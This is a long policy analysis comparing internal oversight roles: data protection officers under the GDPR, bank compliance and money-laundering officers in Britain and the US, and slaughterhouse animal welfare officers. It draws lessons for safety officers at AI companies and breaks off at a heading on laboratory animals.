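Three bills in the US Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would rely more on the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

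None of these central provisions requires a company to appoint a named safety officer, although a bill could include that among its lesser requirements. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would come closest to an internal safety role, since they would work alongside staff and see problems early. They would answer to the government, so a chief executive could not dismiss them for objecting to a launch. But staff might be less open with a government official than with a colleague.

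## Data protection officers in Europe

The EU has much longer experience with another internal adviser, the data protection officer, who checks how an organisation handles personal data. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, made the role compulsory for many organisations across the EU when it took effect in May 2018. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer, according to research cited in the European Data Protection Board's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The board, or EDPB, brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

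The law gives these officers unusual access and protection but no power to order a change. That power belongs to the regulators, who can investigate an organisation, order it to comply and often fine it.

### What the law gives the officer

An organisation must appoint a data protection officer if it is a public authority, if its core business requires it to monitor people regularly on a large scale, or if its core business involves large amounts of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. A hospital needs an officer, and so does a security firm that watches shopping centres, but a doctor who practises alone does not. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of Europeans probably needs one. Its officer would deal only with personal data and would have no say over other risks, such as the model helping someone build a weapon.

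The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor. The GDPR lists the minimum tasks:

- inform and advise the organisation and its staff about their legal duties;
- monitor whether they comply, which includes training and audits;
- advise, when asked, on impact assessments, which are written studies of the risks that a planned use of data poses to people;
- cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact point.

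The organisation must involve its data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. It must provide the necessary resources and access to the data. It may not instruct the officer on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, explained these rules in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), which the EDPB later endorsed. Managers may not tell the officer what conclusion to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the regulator. A delayed promotion can count as a penalty, and so can threatening the officer with a penalty.

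The officer has some form of the first six of the nine powers listed in the first section, from receiving concerns to reporting outside the organisation, but cannot withhold approval, stop work or compel remediation. The organisation makes these decisions and remains liable for them. The officer is not personally responsible if the organisation breaks the GDPR, whereas compliance officers in some banks can be held liable for certain failures.

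Reporting outside the organisation is the most unusual of the six. Officers must keep their work confidential, but the guidelines say they may still contact the regulator for advice. They don't need a manager's consent to do so, whereas people in many internal safety roles would. However, the GDPR does not expressly oblige officers to report their employer's breaches.

### When management rejects the advice

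Suppose a hospital wants to send five years of appointment records to a firm that predicts which patients will miss a visit. The hospital's data protection officer reads the impact assessment and advises removing names and diagnoses first. The operations director refuses to remove the diagnoses because the predictions would be less accurate without them.

Under the guidelines, the officer should be able to explain the objection to the director and the hospital's top management. If the hospital goes ahead anyway, it should justify in writing, in its impact assessment, why it did not take the advice. For disagreements that don't involve an impact assessment, the guidelines recommend recording the reasons as good practice. Neither rule appears in the GDPR's articles on the officer, so a hospital that records nothing has not necessarily broken the law. But the hospital must be able to demonstrate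 that it uses data lawfully, which is harder without records.

Having to write down reasons could change the director's decision. The director needs a justification that a stranger would accept, and may decide that removing the diagnoses is less trouble. Top managers who hear the objection directly may also overrule the director, because they know the hospital will be liable.

If a patient complains or the data leaks, a regulator that asks for the record will learn that the hospital knew about the risk and chose to accept it. Regulators consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they decide on a fine, and a written warning makes it hard for the hospital to plead ignorance. The regulator can also order the hospital to make the change the officer recommended.

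The pressure that a written record puts on managers depends on how likely they think a regulator is to read it. Most organisations can reasonably expect that nobody outside will ever ask for a particular assessment. A record can also protect an organisation that has fixed nothing, because a well-argued refusal to follow the officer's advice looks like careful judgement. Managers who worry about the record can ask for advice by telephone, or ask too late for the project to change. The officer may soften the written advice because they have to keep working with the same people.

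The emailed warning about monitoring at OpenAI apparently put little pressure on the executives who received it, perhaps because they did not expect an outsider to read it. A data protection officer can make outside scrutiny more likely by going to the regulator before any harm occurs. In the hospital example, the officer could ask the regulator whether sending diagnoses to the firm is lawful. If the regulator thinks it is unlawful, the director will find that view much harder to dismiss than the officer's. But the director will probably guess who asked, and may stop inviting the officer to early meetings. An officer who calls the regulator about every disagreement could lose the chance to catch problems while they are still easy to fix.

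### Dismissal and conflicting posts

The GDPR bans employers from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job, but allows dismissal for other reasons, such as theft or harassment. Cases are more difficult when the employer gives an ordinary business reason.

In July 2018 the German company Leistritz gave notice to its head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer, saying that it would outsource her work as part of a restructuring. According to Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*, German courts found that the company needed just cause to dismiss a data protection officer and that a restructuring did not qualify. Leistritz appealed, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

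The court held in *Leistritz* (2022) that a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as this does not undermine the regulation's aims. A national rule would go too far if, for instance, it forced a company to keep an officer who was no longer qualified. Officers' protection therefore varies by country. Under the GDPR alone, an officer dismissed in a restructuring would have to argue that the restructuring was a pretext. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 face a similar difficulty, since the company gave a reason unrelated to their warnings.

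The second German case, the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), involved an officer who also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees in dealings with management. According to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*, the company removed him as officer at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia. X-FAB argued that his two roles risked a conflict of interest, and he sued to get the post back.

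The CJEU again allowed Germany to require just cause for removal. It also ruled that an officer may not have other duties that involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. National courts must judge from the circumstances of each case whether chairing a works council creates such a conflict, as FGvW's *Works Council Chairman and Data Protection Officer* explains. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two posts typically conflict and that the company had been entitled to remove the officer.

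A regulator may itself want an officer removed, as in X-FAB, where the regulator doubted that the officer could supervise the company independently. Strong protection from dismissal is only desirable if someone can still remove an officer who is unsuited to the role.

The guidelines list posts that will often conflict with the role, including chief executive, head of marketing and head of IT. Less senior posts can also conflict if their holders decide how to use personal data. A similar rule at Anthropic would probably prevent its chief science officer from also serving as Responsible Scaling Officer.

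The Belgian regulator applied this principle to a less obvious combination of roles in April 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000, whose data protection officer also headed its compliance, risk management and audit departments. All three departments check other people's work, but they also use personal data themselves, and their head decides how. The regulator concluded that he could not supervise those decisions independently.

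The fine was tiny for Proximus, which had revenue of more than €5 billion a year. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on data protection officers, so the maximum for Proximus would have been over €100 million. The decision probably influenced other companies more through its reasoning than through the size of the fine, because many had combined the same posts.

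A separate regulation gives data protection officers in the EU's own institutions stronger protection. An institution needs the consent of its regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), to dismiss an officer before their term ends. In January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on how to request that consent (EDPS, 2026). Its *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), published the month before, updated its advice on officers' independence. Requiring consent in advance is better for the officer than a right to sue afterwards, because the officer stays in the post while somebody outside the institution examines the employer's reasons.

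### The European survey

In 2023, twenty-five data protection regulators examined how the role works in practice, using surveys, formal investigations or both. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 28%. The European Data Protection Board published the combined results in January 2024.

The results are probably too favourable, because employers completed 15,108 of the questionnaires and data protection officers only 2,382. The percentages are also averages or medians of national results, so the regulator with the fewest answers (10) could count as much as the one with the most (10,257). Some regulators sent anonymous surveys, while others asked questions in formal investigations, which tended to produce more favourable answers.

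Resources differed sharply between the private and public sectors:

| | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Resources judged sufficient | 91% | 66% |
| Officer has a deputy | 56.3% | 36.4% |
| Officer has a budget | 56.8% | 26.6% |
| Officer manages that budget | 53.4% | 36.3% |

The first row compares four regulators that questioned only private organisations with six that questioned only public ones, so differences between countries and methods may explain part of the gap. But a single Belgian survey showed a similar gap, with 61.3% of public respondents and 33.3% of private ones reporting insufficient resources. The gap is worrying because every public authority has to appoint an officer, and people who distrust how their tax office or town council handles data usually can't switch to another.

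Fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role. Part-time work is lawful, but it increases the chance that an officer's other job will conflict with the role. Up to 15 regulators reported likely conflicts of interest or other risks to officers' independence. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer was part of the highest management. On average, about a fifth of officers took part in decisions on how to use personal data, which is close to the conflict of interest the CJEU described in *X-FAB Dresden*.

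In the median country, nearly 14% of respondents reported that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, although the GDPR forbids this. Some organisations may have reported this to a regulator because they misunderstood the question or did not know about the rule.

Officers also had weaker access to top management than the law requires. On average, 44.5% of respondents expected the officer to report to the highest level of management once or twice a year, and 16.9% did not expect any such reporting. Three regulators found officers who were expected to report to lower levels instead. An officer with two meetings a year can describe general trends but will struggle to get an urgent objection heard unless top managers also accept reports between meetings.

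On average, only 36% of respondents said that their organisation always documented its reasons when it did not follow the officer's advice. Another 19% said it did so most of the time, and 8% said it never did. About a quarter gave no answer. Among those who answered, only about half said their organisation always documented its reasons.

Organisations also can't record a disagreement if they never ask the officer for advice. In the median country, only 22.5% of respondents said the officer was involved every time the organisation dealt with a data protection issue. The question was vague, and some respondents may have counted trivial matters. But a manager who expects an objection has a reason not to ask, and a regulator would then find no record of advice.

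Most respondents thought their organisation followed the officer's opinions well. An average of 60.7% chose "very well" when the organisation answered, compared with 47.3% when the officer answered. The two sets of answers did not come from the same organisations, so the gap is only weak evidence that employers overestimate how well they follow advice. Very few officers thought their advice was followed poorly. An officer who can only advise may therefore have a good deal of influence, at least on routine questions where managers can easily follow the advice.

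Depending on the country, only 0% to 4.35% of respondents reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. Employers supplied most of these answers and had little reason to incriminate themselves, so the true figures may be higher. One regulator pointed out that officers who don't control their own budget may avoid criticising their employer for fear of cuts, and this self-censorship would not count as retaliation.

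### How much the regulator adds

Regulators have enforced the rules on data protection officers unevenly. The Belgian regulator issued eight decisions about the role between April 2020 and August 2023, covering issues such as independence, lack of support and failure to involve the officer. The Polish regulator fined an organisation partly for leaving its officer out of decisions on using data. The Dutch regulator had issued no separate decision on the role by the time of the survey, but it sometimes treated the officer's position as an aggravating circumstance when fining organisations for misusing data. The European Data Protection Board gives the fine on the Dutch tax authorities as the main example.

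Under the Dutch approach, an organisation that ignores its officer's advice and then breaks the law may pay more than if it had never been warned, though it pays nothing extra if it avoids trouble. This should encourage managers to listen when they think a breach is likely to be discovered. It could also discourage them from asking for advice, unless regulators penalise failing to ask at least as heavily. The threat is weaker for public bodies, which regulators in some countries cannot fine at all.

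A pending change to EU law could make regulators less likely to see rejected advice. On 21 October 2026, member state governments agreed their negotiating position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under the amendments, organisations would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. At present they must report any breach unless it is unlikely to pose a risk. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists any change to the officer's role among the amendments.

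Fewer reports would save companies and regulators a good deal of work on minor incidents, but regulators would also have fewer occasions to open a file and find the officer's warning in it. The change is not yet law. Talks were to begin once the European Parliament had agreed its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

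The case for this kind of role is that it complements the regulator. The officer knows what is happening inside the organisation and can object early, while the regulator can order a correction and does not depend on the organisation for a salary. Managers may follow the officer's advice to avoid dealing with the regulator, in which case the regulator's power has an effect even when it is not used. The survey is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because respondents rated how well organisations followed advice in general and did not report how many problems the officer had raised or how many the organisation had corrected. Managers may also have followed the advice simply because it was good.

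This arrangement suits problems that develop slowly much better than fast-moving dangers. If the hospital's records will stay with the prediction firm for years, an order that arrives after six months can still protect patients. But the Hugging Face breach came less than a week after OpenAI restarted its tests. An adviser who saw the danger on the second day could have written a memo and called a regulator the same day, but would still have needed someone at OpenAI to stop the test.

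## Compliance and money-laundering officers in banks

In Britain, when a bank's money-laundering officer suspects that a payment involves the proceeds of crime, criminal law bars the bank from making it until the authorities have had time to respond. A data protection officer has no such power. Officers in banks also risk more personally, since they can face a fine, a ban from their profession or prison, depending on the country and the failure.

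### The nominated officer

British banks must appoint a "nominated officer" to whom staff report suspected money laundering, which means hiding or handling the proceeds of crime. Suppose a cashier notices that a small café pays in £40,000 in cash every week and now wants to send £300,000 to a company abroad. The cashier should tell the nominated officer, because bank staff who suspect laundering and don't report it can go to prison for up to five years.

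The officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA). Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the officer must report as soon as practicable if the cashier's information gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. An officer who suspected nothing can therefore still commit a crime by not reporting if a sensible person would have been suspicious. The maximum sentence is again five years, according to the Gambling Commission's warning to casinos, which also have nominated officers. An officer with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and a court must consider whether the officer followed guidance approved by the Treasury.

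This duty falls on the officer personally. A branch manager who wants to keep the café as a customer can argue with the officer but cannot release the officer from it.

### How the law stops a payment

Bank staff who knowingly handle criminal money risk up to 14 years in prison, but they have a defence if the bank's money-laundering officer has properly consented to the transaction. The officer may consent only if the National Crime Agency (NCA) agrees to the transaction, if seven working days pass without a refusal, or if the NCA refuses and a further 31 days pass. An officer who consents earlier while suspecting that the money is criminal can go to prison.

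If the officer reports the café on a Monday and hears nothing, the bank can send the £300,000 on Thursday of the following week. Most answers come sooner, after 2.8 days on average according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). A refusal gives the police 31 days to ask a court to freeze the money. Courts can extend this period, and Clifford Chance (2025) reports that law enforcement made wider use of extensions in 2023–24.

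The officer's authority to stop a suspicious payment doesn't depend on the employer. A chief executive who ordered the payment would be asking the officer to commit a crime, and any colleague who knew of the suspicion and sent the money anyway would have no defence. By contrast, Anthropic's framework leaves open whether the chief executive can treat the Responsible Scaling Officer's refusal as advice.

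However, this authority covers only particular transactions, so the officer cannot use it to make the bank hire more investigators or repair a faulty monitoring system. It also depends on the officer's own suspicion. The government's explanatory note on *Section 336* confirms that an officer who genuinely suspects nothing commits no offence by consenting. A bank that wanted few interruptions could therefore appoint an incurious officer or run a monitoring system that rarely flags payments to the officer.

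### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank formed from Halifax and Bank of Scotland, was worried about how the whole bank was growing, so a power to stop payments would not have helped him. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said he had warned the board that the bank was going too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. James Crosby, the chief executive, removed him in late 2004 as part of a reorganisation. By Moore's account, the bank gave responsibility for risk to a sales manager who had never been a risk manager.

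HBOS settled Moore's claim for unfair dismissal on terms that required him to keep quiet. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated his allegations and did not uphold them. In 2008 HBOS nearly collapsed, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money. By then Crosby had become deputy chairman of the financial regulator. He resigned the day after Moore's evidence became public, though he denied the allegations.

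The collapse does not prove Moore right on every point. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that the heaviest losses came from corporate lending, while much of Moore's work dealt with sales to ordinary customers, so slower growth in those sales might not have saved the bank. But he had done all his role allowed by advising and by raising his concerns as far as the board, and his job depended on the chief executive whose strategy he was questioning.

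### The Senior Managers Regime

In 2012 the regulator fined Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at HBOS, £500,000 over the bank's failure. He was the only HBOS executive it fined over the failure. Parliament later created the Senior Managers Regime, partly because regulators had found it hard to establish which executive was responsible for what. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016.

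A bank's head of compliance and its money-laundering reporting officer, who is usually also the nominated officer, both come under the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority must approve them before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

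The reasonable-steps test gives officers a self-interested reason to escalate problems. Suppose a money-laundering officer needs ten more investigators and the chief financial officer refuses to fund them. An officer who quietly accepts the refusal may later struggle to show that they did anything about the shortage. If the officer puts the request to the board in writing, the directors may also have to answer for the shortage under their own statements of responsibilities.

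Penalties for individuals have varied a good deal. In October 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Steven Smith, the former money-laundering officer of Sonali Bank's British arm, £17,900 and banned him from similar roles. His failings, which dated from before the new regime, included not reporting weaknesses properly to the board. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. Staley's fine probably helps someone in Moore's position more, because it punished a chief executive for how he treated a whistleblower.

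The regime protects officers less well against dismissal. A bank needs the regulator's approval to appoint a senior manager but not to remove one. It only has to notify the regulator, which can ask questions. The EU's own institutions, by contrast, need their regulator's consent to dismiss a data protection officer early.

### Thomas Haider and the 49 outlets

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. Fraudsters were persuading people, many of them elderly, that they had won a lottery or a prize and had to pay fees in advance through MoneyGram. In 2014, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed a $1 million penalty on him for failing to make sure that the company followed money-laundering law. The case ended in May 2017 with Haider paying $250,000 and being barred from compliance work at any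 money transmitter for three years.

In April 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department gave Haider and other senior managers details of 49 Canadian outlets that had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud involving transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh owned or ran four of them, which had drawn 150 fraud reports. He later admitted that nearly all the money his outlets received came from fraud. *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* states that Haider had "ultimate authority to terminate agents and outlets". When the sales department objected, Haider left the vast majority of the 49 open.

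Haider also admitted organising the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud department's figures on each outlet. This failing is harder to blame on the sales department, because the analysts and the fraud department both reported to him.

Haider gave a different account in a statement in Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017). He said that the sales division had rejected proposals to discipline and terminate agents, and that state regulators had audited the company's anti-money-laundering programmes more than three dozen times and found them satisfactory. The two accounts don't entirely conflict, because he may have formally had the authority but believed, perhaps correctly, that he would lose a dispute with the sales division if he used it.

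Haider's lawyers had argued that American law did not allow penalties on individuals for this kind of company failure, but the judge disagreed, according to Thomson Reuters. MoneyGram had agreed to forfeit $100 million in 2012. The 2017 settlement did not penalise anyone in the sales department.

### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme against it. Its American penalties came to about $3 billion. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) describes what the bank called its "flat cost paradigm", a rule that budgets should not rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth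 about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how people at the bank noticed these gaps and did not fix them. TD admits only the facts in its guilty plea and neither admits nor denies the rest of the order. In 2012 staff proposed a rule to monitor domestic electronic transfers, such as wages and bill payments, but a senior manager rejected it. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review, and the bank told its internal auditors that understaffing was a root cause. Directors of the American parent company also heard about the staffing problem but did not act in time.

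The bank also had rules that could rarely detect what they were meant to. It launched Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, in 2017 and later applied monitoring designed for larger bank transfers. One rule raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle users could send no more than $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. Staff asked for a more suitable rule in October 2020, and the bank introduced it in February 2023. Managers described new rules of this kind as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

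Much of FinCEN's order concerns the officer who was responsible for compliance with American money-laundering law from May 2019 to May 2023. This officer had too little authority. The managers in charge of monitoring technology and operations reported directly to the global head of money-laundering controls at the Canadian parent, and had only a secondary reporting line to the officer. FinCEN found no evidence that the officer ever complained to the directors about this.

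The officer also used the post's authority poorly. Staff drafted a briefing on accounts that received cash in one place and paid it out in another, and suggested that the bank reconsider its rules on cash deposits and look for more of the people involved. The officer told them to delete the suggestions. In some years, the officer's self-assessment listed keeping the programme within its flat budget as an accomplishment, and an officer who expects credit for spending little has a good reason not to tell the board that the budget is inadequate.

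TD made repairs only once investigators were involved. It replaced the officer and nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. In January 2025 it also made the new US officer, Jacqueline Sanjuas, its global head of financial crime risk, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Appoints Jacqueline Sanjuas, Stephen Joyce to Financial Crime Risk Management*. This gave one person two posts that had previously divided authority between them. TD spent US$561 million on the repairs in 2026 and hopes to complete management's part of the work in 2027, according to HeadTopics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts*.

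FinCEN's order penalised TD Bank and referred to the officer only by title. It also required an independent review of which staff took part in the misconduct or failed to escalate it, the first time FinCEN had imposed such a review. Two former mid-level employees were sentenced to 46 and 24 months in prison for their roles in a laundering scheme, American Banker reports. More senior people face civil claims. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that TD and some executives must answer most of an investor lawsuit (Price, 2026, *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit*). An Ontario court has since allowed a class action against the bank and its former chief executive, Bharat Masrani, to proceed, though the defendants deny the claims (HeadTopics, *Ontario court certifies class-action lawsuit against TD Bank over anti-money laundering failures*).

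### Whether officers should be personally liable

Supporters of personal liability argue that a compliance officer otherwise has too little reason to confront colleagues. Closing an outlet or asking for a larger budget annoys them immediately, while nobody may ever see the fraud it prevents. The prospect of a fine gives the officer a personal reason to act anyway. An officer who says their own career is in danger may also persuade a sales director who has stopped listening to arguments about risk. When Haider settled, FinCEN's acting director said that holding him accountable strengthened the profession.

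Tehrani (2017), in *Haider Settlement*, asks what liability managers face when they reject a compliance officer's recommendation. If they face none, the company can blame the officer while the managers who overruled the officer lose nothing. Tehrani also worries that good candidates will avoid the profession and that some people already in it will leave. This is plausible, especially for careful people who check their legal liability before accepting the job, but neither the Haider nor the TD case provides figures on how often it happens. Banking Exchange's *MoneyGram/Haider case* had asked in 2014 whether the penalty was a "chilling effect" or an "extreme performance incentive".

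The TD case is some evidence that the incentive is weak. Reuters reported that compliance officers at big banks watched the Haider case closely. That case ended two years before TD's officer took up the post, yet the officer let known gaps continue for four years. This is only one bank, and officers elsewhere may have insisted on repairs that outsiders never heard about. But a rare penalty many years after the event probably influences an officer less than this year's appraisal.

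Liability seems fairest where the officer could have prevented the harm. A penalty for Haider was reasonable because he could have closed the outlets, though it would have been more convincing if the managers who resisted him had also been penalized. Fining Moore for HBOS's growth would have been absurd. TD's officer did not control the monitoring system but could have told the directors about it, so that case falls somewhere in between. The British regime handles such cases better than a penalty on the compliance officer alone, because the heads of the business also have statements of responsibilities.

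Tehrani suggests that when managers reject a recommendation, compliance staff should escalate it and record their reasons and the likely consequences. This safeguard would help under either country's law.

### Defensive reporting

Personal liability can also lead officers to report too much. A nominated officer who fails to report a criminal payment may go to prison for up to five years, while one who reports an innocent payment usually loses only a little time. Reporting mainly to protect oneself is known as defensive reporting. The prospect of prison is frightening even though the risk of prosecution may be small. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) found that prosecutors had seldom charged anyone in the regulated sector with failing to disclose a suspicion.

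The National Crime Agency received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Banking accounted for more than four-fifths of them. About one report in 15 asked for consent to a transaction. In 2021–22, the agency received 83,000 such requests and refused just over 2,000, many of which it later granted (Financial Institutions News, 2023). It therefore allowed around 98% of the transactions officers asked about.

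These figures are consistent with a lot of defensive reporting but don't measure it. The police may let a payment go ahead because they lack the evidence to freeze it, or because they want to see where the money goes. A report that leads to no immediate action may later help to identify a gang. The number of reports has also fallen slightly, from about 901,000 in 2021–22 (The Paypers), although the prison terms did not change. If fear of prosecution were the main influence on the number of reports, it would probably not have fallen.

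Some reports reveal crimes that the police did not know about. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* for 2023–24 records a 61% increase in refusals of consent where law enforcement had no earlier investigation. The following year, the authorities denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million after requests for consent, 59% more than the year before, although requests rose by only 1%. The IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), from a professional body for insolvency practitioners, concludes that the quality of reports matters more than the quantity. Greater police capacity to act on reports may explain part of the increase in the amount denied.

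Unnecessary reports also harm innocent customers. If a couple's house deposit triggers a request for consent, they may wait more than a week and lose the purchase, and the bank may commit a crime if it tells them why.

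## Welfare officers for animals, factory workers and AI systems

A pig in a slaughterhouse can't complain about its treatment, and a factory worker may be afraid to. Laws in Europe, the United States and India therefore require certain businesses and laboratories to appoint people to look after animals or workers. The powers of these appointees vary widely. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed a similar post for AI systems, although people disagree about whether such systems have any welfare to protect.

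### The slaughterhouse officer

Since 2013, larger slaughterhouses in the EU have had to appoint an animal welfare officer. Under Article 17 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1099/2009* (2009), the officer reports directly to the business operator and must be able to require staff to carry out "any remedial actions necessary" to comply with the rules. Data protection officers lack this power, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may lack it too. Britain kept the article when it left the EU.

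If a worker's electric tongs deliver too little current to stun a pig, the officer can order the worker to stun the animal again and replace the tongs. The problem is harder for the officer to fix if the cause is an old machine or a line that runs too fast, because the operator controls the budget and the pace of work. The regulation puts the officer under the operator's "direct authority", so the officer's orders bind the staff but not the operator. Article 17 also doesn't ban operators from dismissing officers for doing their job, whereas the GDPR includes such a ban for data protection officers.

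The officer must record the action taken to improve animal welfare, keep the record for at least a year and show it to the authorities on request. But the record doesn't have to include action the operator refused to take, so an inspector could read it without learning that the officer had asked three times for a new machine. European data protection regulators recommend that organisations record why they rejected a data protection officer's advice, and a similar rule for animal welfare officers would help.

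Slaughterhouses that kill fewer than 1,000 livestock units of mammals a year, or fewer than 150,000 birds or rabbits, don't need a welfare officer. An adult cow counts as one unit and a sheep as a tenth, so a plant that kills 9,000 sheep a year is exempt. Many plants above the limit are still very small. In *Outcome of audits of EU Member States on animal welfare controls*, Antunes (2016), a European Commission official, described plants with two workers, one of whom was also the welfare officer and had to record his own checks. Antunes presented this as an administrative burden, but it also means that nobody else in the plant is checking that worker.

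### How the role works in practice

François Hochereau and Félix Jourdan, sociologists who had visited 21 French slaughterhouses, gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that followed videos of abuse (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les conditions d'abattage des animaux de boucherie*, 2016). They said welfare officers face a dilemma when an animal arrives injured. If the officer leaves it alive, the state veterinarian may report them for letting it suffer, but if they have it killed, its owner may accuse them of destroying a healthy animal. Some lorries also unload at night, when neither the officer nor the veterinarian is there.

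Hochereau added that state veterinarians had once judged the quality of a plant's checks but now mostly confirmed that the plant had carried them out. This makes the officer's judgement more important. According to ANSES (2015), the French food and workplace safety agency, the officer defines the plant's standard procedures and makes staff follow them. If the officer writes a poor procedure, animals will suffer even when staff follow it perfectly.

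Another witness told the Assemblée nationale that nothing guaranteed the officer's competence or independence, and that at Le Vigan, in southern France, the officer was the head of the slaughterhouse. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale, a minister said the government planned to require an officer in every slaughterhouse, however small, with protection equivalent to a whistleblower's. A member of parliament later described the post, in a parliamentary question, as compulsory everywhere under a law of November 2018. The protection would help an employee who has to confront the owner, but it would do nothing at a plant where the owner is the officer. Extending the rule to tiny plants probably makes that more common.

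Animal welfare groups make similar criticisms. Four Paws' *Slaughtering of Farm Animals* (2023) argues that officers paid by the slaughterhouse eventually adapt to its usual practice. Eurogroup for Animals' *Animal Welfare at the time of killing and slaughter* (2021) describes officers who work under pressure and lack the time to do the job properly. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, and neither gives figures on how many officers its criticism applies to.

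Official inspection figures mostly cover slaughterhouses as a whole. After footage of apparent cruelty at two British plants, the Food Standards Agency inspected every slaughterhouse in Britain unannounced and rated 87% of them good on animal welfare. Thirty-eight needed improvement and one needed urgent improvement. The weaknesses generally concerned appointing welfare officers and using standard procedures, according to Meat Management's *FSA completes review of animal welfare standards in slaughterhouses*.

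*Animal welfare infringements at slaughter in Sweden* (2026) reports that inspectors recorded at least one breach at 84 of 90 planned inspections in 2022. Most breaches were administrative. Written procedures, which are the welfare officer's responsibility, were incomplete at 88% of the inspections. Inspectors found problems with stunning at 27% and with handling at 8%. They found problems with handling, stunning or bleeding at 42% of the inspections with administrative breaches and 13% of those without.

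Better paperwork may therefore help the animals, but it could equally be that badly run plants neglect both their paperwork and their animals. The survey didn't compare plants with and without an officer, so it can't show whether officers make a difference. It also didn't follow the plants long enough to establish whether corrections lasted.

Outside pressure seems to improve the officers' procedures. The Food and Veterinary Office's *Animal welfare at slaughter in Member States*, which summarises 13 EU audits, found gaps mostly where national authorities did not audit how a plant checked itself. At the seminar where Antunes spoke, Malcolm Mitchell presented a study of British slaughterhouses before the regulation took effect. Only one of the 17 plants whose procedures the researchers could judge would have largely complied, but some plants did monitor welfare thoroughly, mainly because of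 large retailers. An officer can probably get a quicker answer by warning that a supermarket may cancel its contract than by citing Article 17.

When an operator won't fix a problem, only the regulator can compel it to. In May 2025 the Food Standards Agency withdrew a West Midlands slaughterhouse's approval to operate because it had repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The plant had accounted for 42 of the 509 breaches found in England and Wales that year (Wynn-Davies and Maher, 2025, *Animal Welfare Report 2024/25*). If it was large enough to need a welfare officer, that officer's orders had not been enough to get the breaches corrected.

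Regulators can also act against individuals. The Food Standards Agency suspended 37 slaughter workers' certificates of competence and revoked eight, according to its *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026). But outside enforcement can be slow. A European Commission audit of Spain found that delays in imposing penalties sometimes prolonged animals' suffering, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission notes progress in animal welfare controls during slaughter in Spain* (2026). An animal may spend only a few hours in a slaughterhouse, so an immediate order from someone on site helps it more than a fine issued months later.

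### Laboratory animals in Britain and America

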